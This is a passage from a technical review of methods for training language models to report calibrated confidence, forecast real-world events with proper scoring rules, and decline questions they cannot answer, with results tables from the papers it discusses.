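Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the Brier penalty without reinforcement learning. After the model answers, their method reads the probability it gives to each possible confidence value from 0 to 100. If qᵢ is the probability of writing i, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)².

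Suppose the answer is wrong and the model has a 70% chance of writing "90" and a 30% chance of writing "50". The loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.64. Training reduces this loss by moving probability towards lower numbers.

RLCR scores only the number the model wrote, whereas this "tokenized Brier" loss gives feedback on all 101 values at once. Unlike Lin and colleagues' method, it requires only a label for whether each answer was right, not a success rate for similar questions. It is also proper, meaning that the model minimises its expected loss by always writing the number nearest to the true probability. For example, a model with a 66.7% chance of being right should write "67" every time.

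Li and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA and tested them on that dataset and four others. Average ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama, from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral, and only from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen. They report that AUROC also improved by up to 14.4% over the best competing method. The models also separated right from wrong answers better when they stated their confidence as "high", "medium" or "low", although their training used only numbers.

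### Confidence values that a model rarely tries

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes, which is a problem if the model almost never states low confidence. Wang and colleagues collected answers to maths problems from three recent open models and found that fewer than 5% came with a stated confidence below 50%. They call this starting distribution of confidence the model's "confidence prior".

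They prove that training pushes the model towards a confidence value in proportion to how often the model already writes it. Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model writes "95" 99% of the time and "40" the other 1%. Although "40" gets more reward, the model seldom writes it, so the push towards it is about 25 times weaker than if the model wrote each number half the time.

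Models that start this way may not adjust enough to difficulty. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B was 39.1% less accurate on one maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. This was the same training run in which ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. However, RLCR did better in the paper's final tests than that training curve suggests. On eight maths datasets, AUROC was 0.82 after RLCR, up from 0.72 for the untrained model. On eight datasets from other subjects, it was 0.69, up from 0.66. Starting habits appear to limit what the model learns about its errors, but it can still learn something.

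Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The original model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own correctness (100% or 0%). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The targets average 60%, which matches the model's success rate.

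The researchers then choose examples so that every target value appears equally often. They also train the model to state low confidence after its wrong answers without training it to imitate the faulty reasoning.

Adding this step before RLCR lowered ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 in maths and from 0.31 to 0.18 in other subjects. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 in maths and from 0.69 to 0.71 in other subjects. The step also improved average calibration and discrimination for four other reinforcement-learning methods.

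### Reading the confidence instead of sampling it

In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to state their confidence still mostly state one of a few values. After Qwen3-8B was trained with RLCR or a similar method, its stated confidence varied no more than if it had chosen evenly among fewer than ten values. It often gave the same confidence for right and wrong answers.

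The CREDO method adds two special tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low, instead of having the model state a number. The confidence is the probability of the "high" token divided by the combined probability of both. If the model gives 45% to "high" and 5% to "low", its confidence is 0.45/0.50 = 90%.

Since this is a formula and not a random sample, the training program can calculate exactly how a small change to the model would alter the penalty. The target is again the average of the answer's own correctness and the share of eight attempts at the question that were right. CREDO also gives more weight to surprising attempts, such as confident mistakes, when training the answers.

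| Qwen3-8B, average over test sets | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, RLCR | 68.2% | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.171 |
| Maths, CREDO | 75.2% | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.086 |
| Code, RLCR | 55.3% | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.146 |
| Code, CREDO | 60.0% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.127 |

CREDO gave users 372 possible cut-offs for discarding doubtful maths answers, compared with 15 for RLCR, but finer confidence scores explain only a small part of CREDO's advantage. When Fan and colleagues averaged RLCR's confidence over the digits the model might have written, its AUROC in maths rose only from 0.83 to 0.85 and its ECE did not improve.

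Direct training on right and wrong answers seems to matter more. In a single training run, the researchers kept the two special tokens but trained them only through the reward, and ECE in maths rose from 0.09 to 0.26. They also trained a model on correctness alone and added a separate output that learned to predict whether each answer was right. This much simpler system had an AUROC of 0.90 and an ECE of 0.11, close to CREDO's 0.93 and 0.09 in the same comparison, but it solved fewer problems (70% against 75%). Its extra output resembles a probe, so a developer who needs only a confidence score may not need CREDO's training method.

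RLCR was also two to three percentage points less accurate here than correctness-only training. One possible reason follows from the p² formula. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the expected reward under correctness-only training but only 0.03 under RLCR, even if the model states its confidence honestly. RLCR therefore gives the model less incentive to improve on hard problems.

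A user sees CREDO's confidence only if the software running the model reads the two token probabilities and displays the result, because the answer itself doesn't include it. This isn't possible on services that hide those probabilities.

### Confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, have the model state two confidence levels, one for its reasoning and one for its answer. They subtract a further penalty from the RLCR reward. This penalty grows with the squared gap between the two levels when the answer is right, and with the square of the confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. They intend this to make doubts about a reasoning step carry over to the answer.

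After training on maths, Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.83 on maths problems, compared with 0.76 for RLCR. On other subjects, its AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.66 for RLCR, and its ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.17. For the older Qwen2.5-7B, ECE on other subjects fell from 0.20 to 0.16, but AUROC stayed at 0.54, barely better than chance.

The new reward favours understatement. If both penalties have a weight of 1, the model earns the most by stating an answer confidence of

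p / (1 + p(1 − p)).

For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, this is 48%, so the reward is no longer proper. The bias can still improve the ECE of a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar subjects.

Lee and Lee tested the two penalties separately on Qwen2.5-7B, and the results suggest that calibration improved because the model stated lower confidence. The penalty on wrong answers alone reduced ECE on other subjects from 0.20 to 0.15, while AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.53. With only that penalty, nothing rewards the model for expressing confidence in its reasoning, so its best strategy is to write 0% every time. The penalty on right answers alone raised AUROC slightly, to 0.55, but left ECE at 0.21. Lowering every confidence score equally can't explain Qwen3-8B's larger gains in AUROC, so the method may do more for stronger models.

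### Several answers with probabilities

A single answer with 40% confidence doesn't show which other answers make up the remaining 60%. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to list three different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. In one example, the model lists tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30% for a patient who has a fever and is coughing up blood. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty for the three.

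The researchers compared this model with one that they had trained to give a single answer with RLCR and then ran three times.

| Task | Right answers per set of three, single → several | First answer right, single → several | ECE of first answer, single → several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 0.65 → 0.77 | 55% → 43% | 0.02 → 0.01 |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | 0.22 → 0.27 | 17% → 19% | 0.13 → 0.31 |
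| Programming | 0.89 → 1.38 | 27% → 48% | 0.53 → 0.37 |

In diagnosis, several conditions can count as right because all are plausible given the symptoms. The model found more of these conditions, but its first suggestion was right less often, so the method suits a doctor who wants a list of possibilities better than one who wants a single best guess. The method also used an average of 510 tokens, compared with 1,378 for three separate runs.

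The poor calibration on HotpotQA comes from another pattern that training did not remove. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidence levels add up to 100%. One of the three answers was right for only 27% of the questions, so the total should usually have been far lower.

### The methods compared

Each row of this table gives a method's effect relative to the alternative named in that row. Results can't be compared directly across rows because the models and test sets differ.

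| Method | Training signal | Output | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Success rate on each kind of question | One confidence level | Against a constant: Brier 0.34 → 0.22 on one new set, no gain on another |
| RLCR, Damani and colleagues | Correctness minus a Brier penalty | Answer and number | Against correctness-only reward, trained on HotpotQA, other datasets: ECE 0.46 → 0.21, AUROC 0.50 → 0.68 |
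| ConfTuner, Li and colleagues | Brier penalty averaged over every possible number | One number | Against the untrained models, five datasets: ECE falls by 0.09 to 0.25 |
| CalibSFT before RLCR, Wang and colleagues | Mixture of success rate and correctness, then RLCR | Answer and number | Against RLCR alone, other subjects: ECE 0.31 → 0.18, AUROC 0.69 → 0.71 |
| CREDO, Fan and colleagues | Correctness reward, with confidence trained directly on a similar mixture | Answer, and a ratio of two token probabilities | Against RLCR, maths: ECE 0.16 → 0.10, AUROC 0.83 → 0.93 |
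| RL-ARC, Lee and Lee | RLCR with penalties involving confidence in the reasoning | Answer and two numbers | Against RLCR, Qwen3-8B, other subjects: ECE 0.22 → 0.17, AUROC 0.66 → 0.69 |
| Several answers, Puri and colleagues | Number of right answers minus the average Brier penalty | Three answers with numbers | Against single-answer RLCR, diagnosis: 0.65 → 0.77 right answers per set |

### Recognising errors or lowering every number

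A model that always writes "100%" can become much better calibrated by always writing a lower number. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model was right 62.1% of the time, so writing "62%" after every answer would have given it a Brier score of 0.235, compared with 0.37 after correctness-only training and 0.21 after RLCR. More than four fifths of the improvement was therefore available without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 confirms that the model did learn to distinguish them better, but this gain is much smaller than the fall in ECE suggests.

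Outside the training subject, training can only lower the model's stated confidence, with no other effect. When Wang and colleagues used CalibSFT without reinforcement learning, ECE on subjects other than maths fell from 0.47 to 0.25, while AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. The model's confidence became closer to its average accuracy but less useful for deciding which answers to check.

A model can achieve a higher AUROC without recognising particular errors if it recognises hard questions and gives every answer to them low confidence. Fan and colleagues' tests suggest that this accounts for much of CREDO's success. In one run, they replaced the mixed target with the share of the eight attempts that were right, which gives almost no indication of which ones were right. The AUROC was 0.918 in maths and 0.854 in code, compared with 0.924 and 0.855 when the target was each answer's own correctness.

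If a model states low confidence on questions it often gets wrong, users can check those answers or ask someone else. To test whether the model can also detect a particular error, researchers can compare its confidence in right and wrong answers to the same question. Damani and colleagues did something close to this when they sampled several answers to each question from the RLCR model and chose one by vote. Weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence gave better accuracy than counting the votes equally, which could happen only if right answers tended to get higher confidence than wrong answers to the same question.

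## What does training on real-world outcomes teach a model?

Past events can supply the labels that calibration training needs. If a model forecasts an event from news published before the outcome was known, a proper scoring rule can turn the forecast and the outcome into a reward. Models trained this way become much better calibrated and slightly better at telling which events will happen. Much of what they learn is that most of the events people ask about don't happen. Brier scores in this section use the 0 to 1 scale unless the text says 0 to 2.

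### Turning old news into questions

Suppose the question is whether the Trump administration will announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026, and the cut-off date is 15 January. The model reads articles published by the cut-off and gives a probability. Later articles provide the label, which is 1 if the announcement came in time and 0 if it didn't.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) automate this process in *Future-as-Label*. Their software freezes a news archive at the cut-off and writes yes-or-no questions about what might happen next. A separate model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, uses later news to label each question with its outcome. It isn't shown the forecasts, so its labelling errors don't favour any particular forecast. The researchers discard questions it can't settle with high confidence.

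A single outcome is a very noisy label. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and the model forecasts 10% in one attempt and 30% in another. The 10% forecast gets the better (lower) Brier score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 70% of the time. Training still works on average because the rewards differ in size. The 10% forecast scores better by 0.08 when the event doesn't happen (0.01 against 0.09) but worse by 0.32 when it does (0.81 against 0.49). Over many such questions, the 30% forecast scores better by an average of 0.3 × 0.32 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.04 per question.

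Market prices are a less noisy training target than outcomes, but a model trained on them would also learn the market's mistakes. In a simulation, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) found that outcomes had the lowest bias and highest variance as estimates of the true probability, while early market predictions had the highest bias and lowest variance.

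### Keeping the outcome out of the evidence

A model that can find the answer in its evidence learns to look for it instead of forecasting. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* while building a set of about 52,000 questions with short answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. After their first round of filtering, over 40% of the questions still contained the answer. A model trained on unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting. Training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter produced a better model than training on 30,000 with only the leaked answers removed.

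Search engines can also leak outcomes, because websites update old articles and later events affect which results rank highest. Chandak and colleagues therefore used fixed monthly snapshots of the news, ending a month before each question's resolution date. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let their model search the live web but filtered the results in three ways. They blocked prediction-market sites, removed text dated after the cut-off, and had another model judge each remaining result.

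The model may also have memorized the outcome during its original training. Turtel and colleagues say that all their training events came after the knowledge cut-off of their Qwen3 model, but Chandak and colleagues note that Qwen3's developer has never published a cut-off. The training questions in *Future-as-Label* have cut-offs from July 2024 to January 2025, and the model's weights came out in April 2025, so its original training data could have included some of the outcomes.

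*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids both problems by asking questions about the next day and training on the answers a day later. Over five days, the system discarded about 36% of the questions because it could not retrieve their answers in time. This could skew the training data if some kinds of outcome take longer to appear online.

### How much of the gain was recalibration

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions, using the logarithmic score as the reward. They tested it on 500 later questions from the same pipeline and 293 that people had written for Metaculus.

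| Model | Brier, Metaculus | ECE, Metaculus | Brier, generated | ECE, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Median of seven untrained forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

The trained model beat one seven times its size. However, the untrained model's Brier score was barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%, and much of its problem was miscalibration. Moving every forecast in a bin by that bin's average error lowers the Brier score by at least the square of the ECE. On Metaculus, that reduction is at least 0.218² = 0.047, out of a total gain from training of 0.068. At least two thirds of the gain on both test sets could therefore have come from correcting the untrained model's percentages,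 though a correction fitted to one set of questions would work slightly less well on another. The paper gives no AUROC, so it doesn't show directly how much better the model became at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't.

### Five rewards for the same model

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* reports AUROC and tests whether the choice of scoring rule matters. Three of its authors also wrote *Future-as-Label*, and the others are the statistician Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock of the Good Judgment Project. They trained five copies of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on the same 7,076 questions about events 7 to 90 days away, changing only the reward. Training ran for 200 steps of 32 questions each, less than one pass through the data, with eight forecasts per question.

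All five rewards are strictly proper. They are the logarithmic score, the Brier score, the spherical score and two scores from the beta family. The spherical score is the probability given to the actual outcome divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The beta family lets the designer choose where on the probability scale errors count most. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) those near 50%.

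The table gives results on 965 test questions, with five forecasts for each. Lower is better for every score except AUROC.

| Reward | Brier | Log score | ECE | AUROC | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
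| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

Every reward improved the Brier score by more than chance would easily explain. A forecaster who always said 28.5%, the share of test events that happened, would have scored 0.204. As in *Future-as-Label*, correcting the untrained model's percentages would have achieved more than half of the best improvement. AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.725 to at most 0.751.

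Training also led the models to give many more low-probability forecasts. The paper shows this shift in histograms but doesn't count how many distinct values the models used, and nobody has applied the rounding test to the forecasts. The shift therefore doesn't show whether the models learned to make finer distinctions. The researchers also treated any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%, so the reward gave the models no reason to distinguish between smaller probabilities.

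The differences between the rewards are less certain than the benefit of training, because the researchers trained most versions only once and a second run with different random choices can give a different result. When they trained the logarithmic and Brier versions three times each, both had an average AUROC of 0.740. The logarithmic version had a slightly better average Brier score (0.165 against 0.166) and was better calibrated (ECE 0.043 against 0.066).

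The experiment covers only one base model and one set of news questions. All the rewards used the same training settings, which may suit some better than others. The longest answers were about seven times as long as the shortest, so the versions didn't use equal amounts of computation. Three authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells this kind of training and produced the questions with its proprietary software.

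### Why equally honest rewards teach different things

Two proper scoring rules can differ in how strongly they push a model whose forecasts are still far from the true probability. Suppose the model makes two forecasts for the same event, ten percentage points apart, and the event happens. The table shows how much more the higher forecast scores under each rule.

| Reward | 15% instead of 5% | 55% instead of 45% |
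|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| Brier | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Spherical | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.0005 | 0.15 |

The rules have different scales, so the useful comparison is within each row. The logarithmic score gives an error at the low end over five times as much weight as one in the middle. Beta(8,8) gives almost no weight to the low end, where many of these forecasts belong. This could explain why the Beta(8,8) model remained poorly calibrated and its logarithmic score hardly improved. With unlimited data and training, the five models should give the same forecasts, but after 200 steps each may still make the errors that its reward hardly penalises.

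Even with a proper reward, the training algorithm can teach a model the wrong probabilities. GRPO, a popular algorithm, subtracts the average reward for a question from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the spread of the rewards. In the earlier example of a 30% event, that division would make every win count equally, regardless of its margin. The 10% forecast wins 70% of the time, so training would push the model towards 10% and away from the true 30%.

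*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a forecasting model with and without dividing by the spread. The division made both the Brier and logarithmic scores worse, mainly through overconfidence, but the model's top choice was right about as often either way. The five-rule experiment and *Future-as-Label* both leave out the division.

### Bias, information and noise

Two forecasters can have the same Brier score for different reasons. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates three sources of error, using an example in which forecasters predict whether two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads. The Brier scores in the table follow from that example.

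| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | Always 25% | 0.188 |
| Also sees the first toss (information) | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Sees nothing and believes heads has a 60% chance (bias) | Always 36% | 0.200 |
| Sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first (noise) | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |

The second and fourth forecasters give the same two numbers equally often, so only comparing their forecasts with the outcomes can tell them apart. The researchers' statistical model does this over many real events. It measures whether a group's forecasts are too high or too low overall (bias), how much they vary with the outcomes (information), and how much they vary for other reasons (noise). It counts overconfidence as noise, because random variation pushes forecasts too far towards 0% and 100%. The estimates depend on the assumption that the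 underlying judgements are normally distributed.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to Good Judgment Project forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. The five-rule experiment did the same for its trained models. The table shows how much each source contributed to the improvement, as a percentage of the comparison group's Brier score. A negative number means the source got worse.

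| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone, trained in probability against untrained | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Untrained people, in teams against alone | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Superforecasters against untrained people working alone | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |
| Model, logarithmic reward against no training | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Model, Brier reward against no training | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
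| Model, spherical reward against no training | 6.4% | 2.2% | −0.4% |
| Model, Beta(2,8) reward against no training | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Model, Beta(8,8) reward against no training | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |

For people, the largest benefit was always less noise, even though the organisers had designed the probability lesson to reduce bias. Superforecasters apparently succeeded more through consistency than by noticing clues that others missed, although the organisers had picked them for consistently good scores. For the models, the largest benefit was usually less bias. A short lesson hardly changed untrained people's tendency to overestimate how often the status quo would change, whereas the models had thousands of outcomes to learn from.

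The models may have learned to give lower forecasts partly because only 27.0% of the training events happened, almost the same share as in the test. Lower forecasts would be less accurate on questions where most answers are yes. They should still help on many questions that people write, since the status quo usually held in the human tournament too.

Noise is also the easiest of the three errors to remove afterwards. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) found that simple averaging of people's forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. Taking the median of five forecasts improved the untrained GPT-OSS-120B from 0.186 to 0.179 and the Brier-trained version from 0.165 to 0.161. The logarithmic version, which had the least noise, improved by only 0.003. In the three repeated runs, the Brier version again had more information and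 the logarithmic version less noise, so the Brier version may suit a user who can average several forecasts, and the logarithmic version a user who wants only one.

### What a reward for one final number leaves out

In both experiments by Turtel and colleagues, the reward depends only on the final probability for one date. The model never sees its own earlier forecast, so it isn't directly trained to revise one. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the model weighed opposing arguments fairly, so a poor argument gets the same reward as a sound one if both lead to the same probability.

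A published example from Afifi and colleagues shows how this can happen. The trained model was asked, with a cut-off of 11 June 2026, whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The leak filter rejected pages that the model tried to open, and the model reasoned from Trump's first term and the 2024 election campaign. At one point its reasoning about what he would do included the phrase "if elected 2024". It forecast 20%, and no meeting took place. This was a test, but in training the same forecast would have earned 0.96 out of 1. Xu et al. (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that rewarding a single outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises it.

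Afifi and colleagues let the model choose its own searches during training, so the reward also shaped how it looked for evidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and searches per forecast fell from 3.8 to 2.25. They describe the drop in searches as learned discipline, but a model whose search filter often returns nothing could also learn to give up sooner. The model's Brier score of 0.254 (lower is better) beat Claude Opus 4.5 (0.256) and three other commercial models, but always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25. The betting market scored 0.189 on the same questions.

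*AlphaBet* gives better evidence about what such training improves. It used Ye and colleagues' Forecast-Dojo archive to train the open model GLM-4.5-Air to search for news and forecast the same event on several dates. The model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better. To separate better searching from better judgement, the researchers saved the articles found by the trained and untrained models and gave both sets to each model. Using the trained model's articles instead of the untrained model's improved scores by only 0.014 to 0.016. When both models had the same articles, the trained model's score was better by about 0.06.

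More than half of that advantage remained when the models saw no articles. The untrained model scored 0.801 without them, worse than the 0.771 it would have scored by giving every option the same probability, and the trained model scored 0.765. Training had apparently taught the model to be less confident when it had little information.

Training on several dates per event also worked better than training on one (0.626 against 0.668), with the largest gains on forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. The reward still scored each date separately, and letting the model carry notes from one date to the next didn't help (0.630), perhaps because it wasn't rewarded for notes that improved later forecasts. The model may therefore have benefited from seeing each event with different amounts of evidence, rather than from learning to update its forecasts.

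Rewarding forecasts one at a time doesn't ensure that they are consistent with each other. Chandak and colleagues checked whether related forecasts obeyed the rules of probability. Violations fell by about 15% overall after training, according to their detailed results (44% according to their main text). But they rose by 46% for the simplest rule, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%.

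### Does the calibration carry over to facts?

Chandak and colleagues found that their forecasting training also improved calibration on three sets of questions with known answers: SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (many subjects). The model answered the questions without looking anything up. This is the most direct evidence that practice at forecasting helps a model judge what it already knows.

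But this training was unusually close to a factual quiz. For most questions, the model had to give a short answer and state the probability that it was right, as in RLCR. In smaller experiments, training only on short-answer questions didn't improve yes-or-no forecasts, and training only on yes-or-no questions hardly improved short answers. A model trained like the ones in the five-rule experiment might therefore gain less on factual questions.

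The improvement could also come from the model lowering its confidence on every answer, especially on a test as hard as SimpleQA. The benefit may not depend on forecasting, because *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that calibration training on maths alone also carried over to SimpleQA. A fair test would be to train one copy of a model on forecasts and another on factual questions, with the same reward and answer format, then compare their AUROC on both kinds of question.

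The same work shows that a calibration reward can lead a model to avoid answering. When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only the Brier-based score, their model answered "Unknown" in about 40% of its responses and assigned that answer almost no confidence. Under that reward, an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns at most 0.01 on average, barely above the zero for "Unknown". Adding a point for each correct answer raised that maximum to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of responses.

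## Can a model be trained to decline when it does not know?

Training can make a model decline many questions it would have got wrong, but it usually also makes the model decline some it would have got right. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be. Current models do not reliably take this into account when a prompt states it, so it is hard to make one model that declines at the right point for every user.

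### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points, and declining earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right then earns on average

p − k(1 − p).

This is positive when p(1 + k) is greater than k, so the model should answer only if

p > k/(1 + k).

| Cost of a wrong answer (k) | Answer only above | Average score for an answer with a 60% chance |
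|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 |

A test can set the same thresholds by giving partial credit for declining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and declining t, answering has the higher expected score only when p is above t. Credit of 0.75 for declining therefore sets the same threshold as a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer.

When wrong answers cost nothing, as under correctness-only reward, the threshold is zero, so any guess with a chance of being right beats declining.

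### The case that tests teach models to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to explain why models state plausible falsehoods. Its argument has two parts, one for each stage of training.

The first part concerns pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors, and the task is to tell them apart. Any language model can take this test, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that

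share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × (share it misclassifies on the test) − (valid statements / possible errors) − δ.

The last term, δ, measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. The middle term is also small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that never saw someone's birthday can't tell the right date from the wrong ones, so it will make errors even if its training text contained none.

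The share of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how common such errors will be. In a sample, the share of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could remove these errors by teaching the model to decline, but it often doesn't. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how models are scored. They examined ten influential benchmarks, including SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for declining, and the tenth gave little. Developers use such scores to choose their data, methods and models, so they tend to favour models that guess.

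*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in *Nature*, shows how this can happen by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA's factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but a penalty of just 0.1 points per error would reverse the ranking. When the prompt told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini was also the more accurate (21.8% against 20.2%).

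Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing benchmarks but stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Telling the models that a wrong answer would lose as many points as a right answer would gain raised their scores under that rule by 0.03 to 0.20 points per question. The models also declined more often as the stated penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

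### Objections to the argument

*Innovation* (2026) points out that the mathematical framework behind an earlier version of the pretraining theorem has no notion of truth. In this framework, a "fact" is any statement that could appear in the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if the statement is true. This objection applies less to the newer theorem, which lets researchers define errors as actual falsehoods. The newer theorem assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods, but those in real training text would probably make a model's errors more common.

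The theorem also implies that a model that makes no errors must be poorly calibrated, where "calibrated" describes how the model spreads probability over possible texts. A model that declines every question it can't answer would be poorly calibrated in this sense, but it could still state accurate confidence in the answers it gives.

Guessing raises accuracy scores on benchmarks, but that doesn't show that models guess because of those scores. Testing this would require developing similar models under different scoring rules. GPT-5-mini declined to answer most SimpleQA questions even though its developer faced the same incentives as other developers, so benchmark scores can't be the only influence. Rewarding only correct answers during reinforcement learning is a more direct cause, since it changes the model itself.

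Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. Sorting replies into right, wrong and declined also leaves no place for a useful hedge such as "probably in the autumn".

### From labelled refusals to penalties

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) summarises R-Tuning, an early training method. Researchers first find the questions that a model gets wrong, then fine-tune it to reply "I don't know" to them. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and Lin (2023) report that the model became better at answering questions it knew and declining those it didn't, and that this ability carried over to other tasks. But the method does not account for how harmful an error would be. It also treats each question as either known or unknown, although a model may get the same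 question right in four attempts out of ten.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) used a method called reinforced hesitation, which gives the model a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −k for a wrong answer. They trained a separate copy of the model for each value of k.

Some of the copies were trained on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty for wrong answers, the model answered almost every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty of 1, it declined about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. With a penalty of 10, it declined 97% of the easier puzzles early in training, then fell back to about 10%. With a penalty of 20, it learned to decline everything. A heavy penalty can apparently favor declining so strongly that a model stops answering before it has learned to solve the puzzles.

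Training one model for all penalties worked badly, though it would be more convenient than training separate copies. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on maths problems with a penalty that ranged from 0 to 10 and appeared in the prompt. The share of problems it declined varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 across the separately trained copies.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar failure. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a random confidence threshold in each prompt and a matching penalty for wrong answers. The threshold hardly affected how often the model declined, and the model declined too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. They then trained the model to answer and state its confidence, and applied the threshold afterwards. On a hard maths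 test, this more than doubled the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds, compared with answering every question. GPT-5's ratio improved much less. These gains are relative to each model's own starting point, so they don't mean that the small model solved more problems than GPT-5.

### Errors avoided and right answers lost

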